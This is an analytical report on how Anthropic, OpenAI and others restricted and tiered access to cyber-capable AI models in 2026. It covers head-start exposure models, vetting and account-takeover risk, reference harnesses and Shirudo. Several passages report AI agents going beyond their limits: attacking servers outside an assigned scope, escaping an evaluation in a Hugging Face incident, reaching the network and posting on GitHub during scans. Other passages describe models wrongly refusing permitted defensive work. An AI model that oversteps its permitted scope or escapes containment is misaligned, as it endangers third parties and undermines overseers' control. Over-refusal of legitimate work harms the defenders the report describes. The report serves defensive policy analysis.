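OpenAI responds that a very small group of partners "misses the central challenge". Glasswing's partners can fix the operating system that a hospital runs, but not the hospital's forgotten accounts or badly configured network. National defence also depends on local governments, banks, infrastructure operators and many others who were not partners.

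Withholding also concentrates power and risk. Platformer quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project. The model had also become more worth stealing. A thief would have it while most defenders did not, which is the overhang that the 2025 framework warns about. Withholding therefore makes sense only if the developer can protect the model and its partners use the time well.

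### Cost and publicity as explanations

Some doubt that safety is the main reason for these restrictions, and Techzine thinks cost is more likely. It cites estimates that Mythos and GPT-5.5 have around 10 trillion parameters, and calculates that the hardware serving one such model could serve more than 30 users of Google's much smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash. Techzine admits that this is "napkin math" based on speculation about the models' size, but argues that its conclusion would hold even if the figures were quite different.

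Cost may well have played a part. Anthropic planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once they had used their credits. But a shortage of computing power would explain high prices or strict quotas better than it explains identity checks. Cost also does not easily explain why OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of the already widely available GPT-5.4 that presumably cost about the same to run.

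Willison, an independent software developer, writes that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he found the restriction "a reasonable trade-off". He looked up the OpenBSD fix in the project's public history and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also cited maintainers who were seeing the change themselves. One of them, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said he was spending hours a day on security reports, many of them "really good".

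Axios also mentions the objection that many flaws found with AI are neither new nor easy to exploit. This is a fair criticism of headline totals, but it applies less well to the Linux attack, in which Mythos Preview gained full control of the machine. A restriction can bring a company publicity or save it money and still be the right decision, so asking how much harm it could prevent is more useful than guessing at the company's motives.

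### An illustrative head start

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in the world's software, and no new flaws appear. Attackers can't use any of these flaws until they have the model or an equivalent one, and then they can use every flaw that is still unfixed. Each unfixed flaw adds one flaw-month of exposure for every month that attackers have such a model.

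With open release, everyone gets the model on the same day, and defenders fix 30% of the remaining flaws each month. Attackers can use 1,000 flaws in the first month, 700 in the second, 490 in the third and so on. The total is 1,000 ÷ 0.3, or about 3,333 flaw-months.

Now suppose the developer gives selected defenders a six-month head start. Because fewer people are working on the problem, they fix only 20% of the remaining flaws each month. After six months, 1,000 × 0.8⁶ = 262 flaws are left. Attackers and all the other defenders then get the model, and the monthly rate rises to 30%. Exposure is 262 ÷ 0.3, or 874 flaw-months, about a quarter of the total under open release.

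In general, exposure is N × (1 − h)ᵀ ÷ r, where N is the number of flaws, h is the share fixed each month during the head start, T is the head start in months, and r is the share fixed each month afterwards. The table applies it to several cases.

| Case | Fixed monthly during head start | Fixed monthly afterwards | Flaws open when attackers get access | Exposure in flaw-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
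| Open release | No head start | 30% | 1,000 | 3,333 |
| Six-month head start | 20% | 30% | 262 | 874 |
| Six-month head start, very few partners | 5% | 30% | 735 | 2,450 |
| Rival model ends the head start after one month | 20% | 30% | 800 | 2,667 |
| The same, with very few partners | 5% | 30% | 950 | 3,167 |
| Open release, slow maintainers | No head start | 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Six-month head start, slow maintainers | 10% | 10% | 531 | 5,314 |

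A head start helps much less when there are very few partners. Six months then reduces exposure by only about a quarter, and one month by 5%. In the last two rows, maintainers can fix only 10% a month regardless of who has access. The head start cuts exposure nearly in half in that case, but exposure is still higher than under open release with maintainers who can fix 30%. Helping maintainers work faster could therefore achieve more than restricting the model.

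The biggest omission is marginal risk. The model assumes attackers do nothing until the head start ends, so a head start can never do worse than open release. Real attackers already have tools, which may let them use some share of the open flaws from the beginning. Slower fixing during the head start then leaves those flaws exposed for longer. If defenders fix 20% of flaws a month during the head start and 30% a month under open release, the head start is better only if attackers can already use less than two-thirds of the flaws. If very few partners have access and they fix only 5% a month, the limit falls to one-sixth. The break-even share is the head-start rate divided by the open-release rate (h ÷ r), however long the head start lasts.

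In the extreme case where attackers' existing tools are as good as the new model, its marginal risk is zero and restricting it only slows down repairs. The six-month head start then results in 4,563 flaw-months, or 7,748 with very few partners, compared with 3,333 for open release.

The model's other simplifications affect its results in different directions. In the model, all flaws are equally serious, but partners would probably fix the worst first, which makes a head start more valuable. A flaw also counts as fixed once someone has written the patch, even if users haven't installed it. Real programmers keep adding new flaws, and stronger AI models will find old ones that the current AI model missed.

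### The facts on which the sides part

The two sides disagree partly about how long a head start lasts. In April 2026 Stamos expected open-weight models to catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months". By August, Brockman described open-weight models as only a few months behind, which fits the 4-to-7-month lag that the UK AI Security Institute measured in July. In October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called the defenders' advantage "meaningful but potentially temporary". Several months is long enough to repair a browser, but probably too short for every hospital to update its equipment.

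Partners need to use their access during that time to improve their defences. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* draws the head start as the gap between the defences organisations have put in place and the abilities that are widely available. The curves are illustrative, not measured, but the definition is useful. By that definition, a partner that receives a model in April and starts using it in September has lost most of its head start.

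Marginal risk is harder to estimate. Those who think ordinary models in a good harness can already find most of the same flaws should favour wide release, while those who give more weight to the Firefox comparison should favour a delay. The illustrative model suggests measuring the share of a restricted model's discoveries that attackers could have found and exploited with existing tools. Hadrian and Forescout did not measure this.

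The capacity to fix flaws depends on the kind of flaw. Anthropic focuses on shared software, where a small number of maintainers must make the repairs and more people finding flaws may only lengthen their queue. Restricting access to a short list of partners sacrifices little repair capacity in this case. OpenAI talks more about organisations securing their own code and networks, as Brockman did with his website. Each new user then adds some capacity to fix flaws, so a short list sacrifices much more. Both descriptions are accurate for part of the problem, which is a reason to treat scans of shared software differently from checks of an organisation's own systems.

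The last disagreement is about whether vetting works. If a criminal gets through, defenders lose their head start over that criminal, although the developer may notice and close the account. They lose it over every attacker if somebody steals the model's parameters and publishes them, much as they would if a rival released an equivalent model. OpenAI believes that it can check and monitor thousands of users. Its April announcements give no estimate of how often the checks admit the wrong person, so it is hard to say how many users a developer can safely add.

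## Giving selected or verified defenders access to a restricted model

Anthropic and OpenAI both give some defenders models with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. OpenAI began in February 2026 by checking the identities of applicants, and Anthropic began in April with about 50 organisations it had picked. By October both took applications and sorted approved users into tiers, but they set different boundaries between the tiers.

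### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 outside launch partners, including Google, NVIDIA and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected them to use it on their own systems and on open-source code. They might search source code for flaws, test finished programs without their source code, secure laptops and servers, or run penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. Partners would share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

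Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. It says the cyber abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at writing patches. To keep the hacking ability from criminals, the company therefore had to withhold its best general-purpose model from nearly all its other customers, at least until it could separate that ability from the rest of the model's skills.

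On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group includes industries largely missing from the first, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Many of the new partners maintain code that other organisations depend on. Anthropic looked for partners whose code would cause catastrophic harm if an attacker compromised it, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

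After the expansion, Glasswing had only about 200 partners, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It was still working on a formal access programme. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access to Mythos Preview.

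Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 in November, slightly ahead of that forecast.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it said that no developer, to its knowledge, including itself, had safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level abilities to the public. A week later it publicly released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model. Users with restricted access to Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5, which came without the cyber safeguards.

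Anthropic had said that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, but it gave up some precision in Fable 5. The model's safeguards block certain high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and send them to the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so programmers still get Fable 5 for most work. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would also go to the older model.

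Rerouting a request to Opus 4.8 helps the user more than refusing it, since Opus 4.8 is a capable model and may well answer. But defenders with difficult problems still lose out, because they are the users most likely to need the stronger model. Splitting the release made the model much more widely available for general use but left security professionals dependent on getting access to the restricted version.

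In August, Anthropic expanded defenders' access to Mythos 5. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that security companies built the model into their products, and that Anthropic updated its Claude Security scanning product and opened its Cyber Verification Program to more people.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic had promised the verification programme in April, for professionals whose work would be affected by the safeguards on its next Opus model. At first the programme was free, had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic added Mythos, created three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current terms.

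| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, building ways to detect attacks, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, imitating real attackers, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
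| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

All three tiers include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and differ only in their safeguards. An independent researcher can therefore apply to use Mythos 5.2 with a passport, a paid subscription and a live selfie taken on a phone. In April, Anthropic considered an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for anyone outside a few dozen organisations. Its concern has since shifted from who uses the model towards what each user can do with it.

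Applicants for Red Team Access need much more evidence. An in-house team must show that its organisation runs a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show its members' skill through certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A small testing firm can qualify if its business registration is at least a year old and it has two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

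For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant with the US government. The applicant has to show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain what it cannot do under Red Team Access. Anthropic says most infrastructure operators don't need this tier. Glasswing's members moved into it without a new review for the current models, so they did not have to meet the standard that new applicants now face.

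Even users in the highest tier may not use the models for mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a system offline), physical damage, extortion or election interference. Anthropic also refuses any request with a stated malicious intent and keeps its biology safeguards on.

Monitoring depends on keeping records, so Anthropic requires enrolled users to let it retain their data. By default, people must also be able to review what its automated systems flag. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude, doesn't yet support that review, so most Bedrock customers cannot join through it. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally without retention, but Anthropic then has fewer records to examine if it later suspects misuse. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage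 they control, which might reduce the conflict between these exemptions and monitoring.

By default, members can work only on their own organisation's systems. To serve customers, they need separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the security firm's staff operate the model and customers see only finished work that those staff have reviewed. It also now accepts defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. Customers who could prompt it freely would have most of the member's access without having passed any of the checks.

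### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, so that the model's safeguards would interrupt people it trusted less often. Researchers who needed more permissive models could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme.

By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differed by comparing their responses to two requests about a publicly known flaw. The first request was for a working exploit with instructions, and the second was to try that exploit on a live website.

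| Level in May 2026 | Intended work | Response in OpenAI's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards | General work, including programming | Refused to write the exploit, and offered ways to detect and repair the flaw |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Code review, triage, malware analysis, checking that patches work | Wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server, but would not run it against the live site |
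| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | Built a procedure for attacking the live site and tried it successfully on the practice server |

The middle level lets a defender confirm that a patch works, which often requires an exploit, while keeping the exploit on a practice machine. Its safeguards still block malware deployment, credential theft, attacks on other people's systems, and methods for hiding in a system or staying there after a break-in. GPT-5.5-Cyber will go further, but a web address doesn't show whether the user owns the site or has permission to test it. OpenAI therefore relies on stronger identity checks, an approved scope of use and account monitoring. OpenAI selected these examples itself, so they explain its policy well but don't show how consistently the models follow it.

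OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. It recommended the middle level for most defenders.

### Daybreak and the newer cyber models

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for defensive work. Daybreak Red lets them write exploits and simulate attacks with models that OpenAI has trained for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Both tiers are open to approved individuals as well as organisations, whereas Anthropic limits individuals to its lowest tier.

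The Blue tier removes the filters around the model but leaves its trained refusals in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) helps to explain what each tier unlocks by reporting how often different models completed a set of advanced requests, such as getting around log-ins or combining several exploits.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
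| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, because the model itself refused nearly all of them. OpenAI had to train a different model to reduce these refusals. The results show that two users in the same programme can have access to very different capabilities. They don't show how useful Blue is for the more routine defensive work OpenAI designed it for, because the test left that work out.

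In one of OpenAI's examples, the request is for a tool that bypasses an operating system's password protection and reads private browser data. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.6 Sol and even GPT-5.5-Cyber refused. A penetration tester might need such a tool to show what an intruder could take, but a thief could also use it. At this level of access, safety depends almost entirely on who the user is and what OpenAI can see them doing.

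GPT-5.6-Cyber was also better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but it did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, partly because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. On a harder exploit-writing test, Sol scored highest under the standard limits. A defender who mostly reviews code would have gained little from moving up to Red.

GPT-6 Cyber may have changed that in November. OpenAI says the model outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, according to Shao, and had already rated Astra at its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI planned to give all Red customers access to GPT-6 Cyber within weeks, and it also let more Blue users test Astra early for defensive work. Red now offers more ability as well as fewer refusals, so wrongly admitting someone risks more harm than it did in May.

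### Reaching defenders through other companies

Organisations that can't run a cyber model themselves can still benefit from one through OpenAI's partner programme. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, which can use Blue or Red in their products and in work for customers. Customers never get access to the model. The partner and customer agree on what the partner may test, and the partner reviews the findings before anyone acts on them.

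Working through a partner should reach far more organisations than individual vetting could, and the partner's staff can tell which findings matter. But OpenAI learns less directly who benefits and what they need. A partner with many customers also becomes an attractive target for attackers, because its account has access to a permissive model and the partner has legitimate reasons to probe many networks.

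In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to cover access, training and support in the United States and abroad. Its product page, *Daybreak*, advertises "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". Without training and support, a water utility could use the credits only if it already had someone to run the model and act on the results.

Google has a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program. It had previously emphasised a cheap, lightweight model for repeatedly scanning large amounts of code. Shao reports that it now also offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most capable models, without cyber safeguards. Microsoft was a launch partner of Anthropic's Glasswing, and customers of Microsoft's Foundry cloud service can apply for any of Anthropic's three tiers.

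### Defenders who are left out or dependent

Small defenders have better options than they had in April, but the requirements still favour organisations with specialist staff. Anthropic will require even Defense Access users to have phishing-resistant log-ins from 15 December 2026. It will also stop them from using API keys, the codes that identify a program to Anthropic's service. An administrator at a large company can replace the keys in an afternoon, but a school district might have to hire someone to do it. Smaller firms may also find it hard to get into Red Team Access while Anthropic has a backlog of applications, though they receive any lower tier they qualify for while they wait.

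Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is quick for an identity check but very slow for a hospital under attack. Anthropic's public models can sort security alerts, but their safeguards may interrupt malware analysis, which the hospital might need that same night. Defenders would therefore benefit from applying before they need access.

Foreign defenders may also be refused access because of where they operate. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers local laws and whether someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms whose main customers are military, intelligence or law-enforcement agencies. OpenAI is also tightening access for high-risk organisations and jurisdictions, according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted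 Access Cyber members*.

These concerns are reasonable, because a government that could order a local company to lend out its account would gain a powerful tool for attack. But a hospital in that country isn't responsible for the law, and it faces the same criminals as hospitals elsewhere. A European power grid operator that wants Specialized Access must also satisfy an American company working with the American government.

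Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw approved access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A security team that has built its daily work around one model could therefore lose it because of a mistaken alert. The team could reduce this risk by getting approval from a second developer or keeping an open-weight model as a fallback. The open-weight model would probably be some months behind the restricted one, but no developer could withdraw access to it.

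Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they help decide which security companies can use the strongest tools. Both also sell security products, so the firms they choose among may be their partners, customers and competitors. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind. An outside body with published criteria would resolve much of the conflict of interest, but it might be slower, and it would need enough technical staff to judge the applicants.

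### Stolen accounts and the effect of scale

A criminal who cannot pass an identity check may try to take over the account of someone who can. OpenAI has tightened its rules for individuals in stages. From 1 June 2026, those using its most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, a set of protections against takeover. From 1 September, individual members needed a hardware-backed passkey, which responds only to the genuine site, so a fake log-in page can't capture a usable credential. Biometric Update reports that members who don't comply return to ordinary access, and that applicants go through a government ID check and other checks, such as one on the health of their device.

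API keys are a separate weakness, because anyone who copies one may be able to use the account without logging in. Anthropic has required members to replace their keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network connections.

Even well-protected accounts can be taken over, and the risk that criminals take over at least one grows as a programme adds accounts. As a hypothetical example, if each account independently had a 0.1% chance of takeover in a year, the chance of at least one takeover among n accounts that year would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

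| Number of accounts | Chance of at least one takeover in a year | Expected takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% | 0.025 |
| 200 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 100 |

A developer can reasonably hope to keep every criminal out of a few hundred accounts, but with tens of thousands it should assume that some will get in and concentrate on detecting them quickly. This supports Anthropic's decision to cap users on its higher tiers. In its developer console, Anthropic counts administrators as users and cuts off every workspace if the organisation exceeds its limit. The Defense Access tier has no default cap, and on Team plans it applies to everyone in the organisation, including people who never do security work. That seems an avoidable weakness, although the tier allows less than the others.

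Real accounts aren't independent, because one flaw in a shared log-in service could expose many at once. They also differ in value, since taking over a GPT-6 Cyber account would be far more serious than taking over a Blue account.

A vetted researcher can copy, lose or sell an exploit or a report on an unfixed flaw, and closing the researcher's account doesn't undo that. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it withheld the details of many unfixed flaws and published cryptographic hashes of them, which are short fingerprints calculated from the text. Readers can't work out the details from a hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, readers can use the hash to check that the company wrote them down in April. The hashes don't stop anyone who has the details from leaking them.

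### Wrongful refusals and agents that go too far

Defenders admitted to a programme still encounter refusals. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly because researchers had complained about persistent refusals from its predecessor. Anthropic warns approved members that its models may still block permitted work while the company refines its safeguards.

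If a model refuses to continue halfway through an investigation, the analyst has to finish by hand or move the case to another system. An attacker using a model without safeguards doesn't have this problem. OpenAI's completion rates show which model will attempt advanced work, but they don't measure wrongful refusals, because the test doesn't establish whether each request came from someone with permission. It would be more useful to report the share of permitted requests from approved users that the safeguards block, ideally for each tier.

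OpenAI says that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment as well as misuse. For example, an agent that a penetration tester assigns to attack one server might also attack another company's server without being asked. OpenAI advises users to run such agents in isolated environments, away from important systems and the open internet, and to specify which systems the agents may access. It also encourages users to turn on a feature that reviews actions needing extra permissions before the agent takes them.

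OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set. This is a promising change because identity checks can't catch an agent that exceeds an honest user's instructions. But if a user lies about having permission, the scope will be wrong, and the model might still follow it exactly.

### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic has also used a model for defence without giving outsiders access to it. Its *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes several months of work with an unreleased research model. The post presents five attacks that needed little or no action from the victim, including running code through Chrome after one click, getting past Android's lock screen, crashing Windows remotely, and running code on a Linux machine without a click.

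When a developer lets only its staff use a model, outside defenders benefit just from the resulting reports and patches. The developer does not have to vet users, and there are no customer accounts to steal. But progress is limited by how much its staff can review. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 possible flaws that its latest models had found in important software. The company also chooses what to examine, and it is unlikely to choose the private network of a small hospital.

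AI developers may start keeping more of their models internal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, so the worry is evidently widespread, but employees' fears are weaker evidence of danger than test results would be.

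Anthropic replied to Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and there are good reasons to agree. Someone could steal the model's parameters, or an employee could misuse it. An agent could also escape a test. The incident involving Hugging Face arose from OpenAI's own evaluations, so restrictions on customers would not have prevented it. OpenAI said afterwards that neither GPT-5.6-Cyber nor any other model it was about to release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face.

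## Publishing the code of defensive tools

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their strongest models but publish security tools that anyone can copy and change. Much of this code does little without a model.

### What developers publish and what they keep

A release of this kind usually contains prompts, a program that leads the model from one step to the next, and scripts that set up an isolated environment. It may also include deliberately flawed code to practise on. The prompts may be worth more than the rest. *Build your own vulnerability harness*, from the internet company Cloudflare, says the "real value" of the company's harness is in its prompts, which its engineers carried over almost unchanged from a much simpler version.

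The model stays with the developer and keeps its usual safeguards, so users whose requests are refused too often still have to apply for vetted access. Developers also have good reason to withhold unfixed flaws they have found with similar tools, because attackers could exploit them immediately.

Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand* offers the company's open-source reference tools to every security team, including those without access to Mythos Preview. Releasing them this widely is sensible if most of the danger comes from the model. Forescout's tests give that idea some support, since the harness helped mainly by dismissing false alerts, which are a bigger problem for maintainers than for attackers.

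### Anthropic's harness, step by step

Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026) came out in May and draws on the company's work with security teams since the launch of Mythos Preview. Part of it is a set of skills, which are written instructions that a person runs one at a time in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The rest is a pipeline in which several agents autonomously search for flaws, check them and propose patches.

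The work starts with a threat model, a document that sets out what a system does, which inputs it trusts and how someone might attack it. Claude drafts one from the code and the record of past flaws, and can then interview somebody who knows the system. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), the guide that accompanies the harness, describes one team with a false-positive rate of 40% even though its proofs of concept worked, because the owners of the code didn't consider the behaviour a security problem. Another team found that 90% of the model's findings were exploitable when a system had a well-defined threat model. Anthropic doesn't name the teams or describe their code, so the percentages may not carry over to other projects. But a threat model plausibly helps, because a language model often can't tell from source code whether only trusted staff can edit a configuration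 file.

Suppose a team runs the pipeline on the invented image library, the one that doesn't check the length of a picture's title.

1. The pipeline compiles the library with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program and prints a report when it misuses memory. It puts the result in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run.
2. An agent reads the source code and divides up the parts that handle outside input. One part might read titles and another colours.
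3. Several agents search these parts at the same time, each in its own container. They make malformed pictures until one crashes the library three times out of three.
4. A new agent tries the picture in a fresh container. It receives nothing else from the agent that made it.
5. Another agent compares the crash with the flaws already reported and decides whether it is new, a better example of a known flaw, or a duplicate.
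6. The next agent writes a report on how an attacker could reach the flaw, what they could do with it and how serious it is.
7. On a separate command, an agent writes a patch. A grading agent then confirms that the library still compiles and passes its tests, that the picture no longer crashes it, and that a new search finds no way around the patch.

Anthropic uses separate agents to find flaws and to check them because, in its early attempts, agents that did both discarded real flaws that a separate checker would have confirmed. A checker that sees the finder's reasoning may also agree with it too readily. Across the teams in Anthropic's guide, adding an agent that tried to disprove each finding roughly halved the number of unexploitable findings. Requiring that agent to build a proof of concept brought false positives close to zero. This is consistent with the 40% rate at the team whose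 findings were all reproducible, because a proof of concept shows that a flaw is real, but its owner may still not care about it.

Anthropic says that automatic triage and patching remain open problems, that maintainers can't always use a patch that passes every check, and that many partners now find these steps the slowest. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for only 97.

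### Keeping the agents contained

The pipeline runs programs that its agents are trying to break, so it will not start outside gVisor unless the user overrides the check. gVisor is software that adds a barrier between a container and the host computer. The agents' containers can connect only to the service that runs Claude. The interactive skills are less risky because most only read and write files, and a person approves each action.

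Two incidents in Anthropic's guide show why a prompt isn't enough to contain an agent. One team wrongly told the model that it had no network access, and the model discovered that it could download files from GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code. Another team saw an agent answer a question on a project's public GitHub page during a scan. Neither agent did any harm, but an agent that knows of an unpublished flaw could do a lot of harm by posting it publicly.

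The guide recommends running the target in a small virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer. The harness uses gVisor containers instead, so a cautious team may want to strengthen the isolation before scanning anything sensitive.

### Coverage and running costs

By default, the pipeline looks for memory flaws in C and C++ code. A crash makes these flaws easy to confirm. Many other serious flaws, such as missing permission checks, don't cause crashes, so a clean result is little evidence that the code is free of them.

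To adapt the pipeline, a team has to decide what counts as evidence of a flaw, what a proof of concept looks like, and how to build and run the target. For a web service, the proof of concept might be a series of requests, and the evidence might be an unexpected network lookup. One of the skills edits the harness to fit the target. Anthropic suggests spending the first two days on practice targets and the rest of the week on this adaptation, then starting regular scans in the second week. It calls the schedule ambitious, and a team without a security engineer would probably take much longer.

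The code is free, but users have to pay for the model that it runs on. Anthropic advises users to expect each agent to use about 10,000 new input tokens and 2,000 output tokens a minute, or 600,000 and 120,000 an hour. Endor Labs' *The token economics of using AI coding agents for security tasks* gives mid-2026 prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, and double that for Fable 5. The table also includes Mythos Preview, at the prices Anthropic set for Glasswing partners.

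| Model | One agent for an hour | Ten agents for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $6 | $480 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12 | $960 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | $30 | $2,400 |

These are slight underestimates because they leave out text stored from earlier requests, which the service charges for at a lower rate. Fable 5 may also be poor value here for users without vetted access, because its safeguards send some security requests to Opus 4.8.

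One run is rarely enough, because models are somewhat random and a second run on the same code can find flaws that the first one missed. Anthropic also recommends scanning again whenever the code changes significantly. Endor Labs, which sells security products, asked Claude what it would cost a company with 150 developers to use AI for code security for a year, and Claude estimated $600,000 to $1.3 million. That figure is weak evidence, since it is a chatbot's estimate in a vendor's marketing, and it covers far more work than an occasional scan. But even $480 is a lot for a volunteer maintainer, who would do better with donated credits or a free service such as OSS Scanner.

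### Publishing without maintenance

Anthropic doesn't maintain the harness or accept contributions to it, and calls it "a reference, not a product". It still attracted a lot of interest. SourcePulse's *defending-code-reference-harness* counted 3,228 GitHub stars about two weeks after Anthropic created the project, though people use stars as bookmarks, so they show interest rather than use.

Each user has to keep the sandbox and other components up to date, which matters more than for most tools because the harness deliberately runs dangerous inputs. Users also can't add improvements to the version that newcomers will find first. A team that adapts the pipeline to Java, for example, can publish its work only as a separate copy. The prompts will also become outdated. Anthropic has found that newer models search better with short prompts than with long checklists, so instructions that help one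 model may hinder the next.

Publishing the code without maintaining it was probably still better than not publishing it. Maintenance would have taken engineers away from other work, and users have to adapt the code to their own systems anyway. The code is more useful to a company with a security team than to a small organisation. Anthropic directs anyone who wants a managed option to Claude Security, its commercial scanning product.

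### How Shirudo shields a running system

Even a good patch for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, may have to wait, because installing a new kernel version usually means restarting the machine, and large companies restart theirs on a schedule. *shirudo*, by Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki, cites Cloudflare, which restarts its servers over a four-week cycle. When a serious Linux flaw called CopyFail appeared in May 2026, Cloudflare used a temporary block instead, which still took 26 to 30 hours to reach every machine. The three developers want to cut that time to much less than a day.

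OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, Japanese for "shield", on 23 November. Isovalent, the part of Cisco that developed the tool, explains in *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo* that a shield can block the path an exploit needs, replace the vulnerable code, or just record exploit attempts.

Shirudo relies on eBPF, a feature that runs small programs inside the Linux kernel without a restart. The kernel first checks that each program can't crash the machine. The program then attaches to an event, such as an application opening a file, and can allow or block it. A shield for the image library might reject any title too long to fit.

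Isovalent's older tool, Tetragon, has people write rules in a policy language, while Shirudo has AI agents write programs that run inside the kernel. Isovalent argues that agents are good at code and that a policy language limits them to what its designers had in mind. The argument seems right, but Shirudo's approach makes the human reviewer's job harder, because a short rule is much easier to approve than a new kernel program.

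The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes how a shield written by an agent reaches a running system. The agent finds a flaw or starts from a public report of one, then reproduces the exploit on a test machine. It writes a shield and checks that the exploit now fails while the service still works. Because an exploit and an ordinary request may use the same Linux operation, the operator can first run the shield in an observation mode, which shows what it would have blocked. If the results look safe, the operator approves the shield for active blocking.

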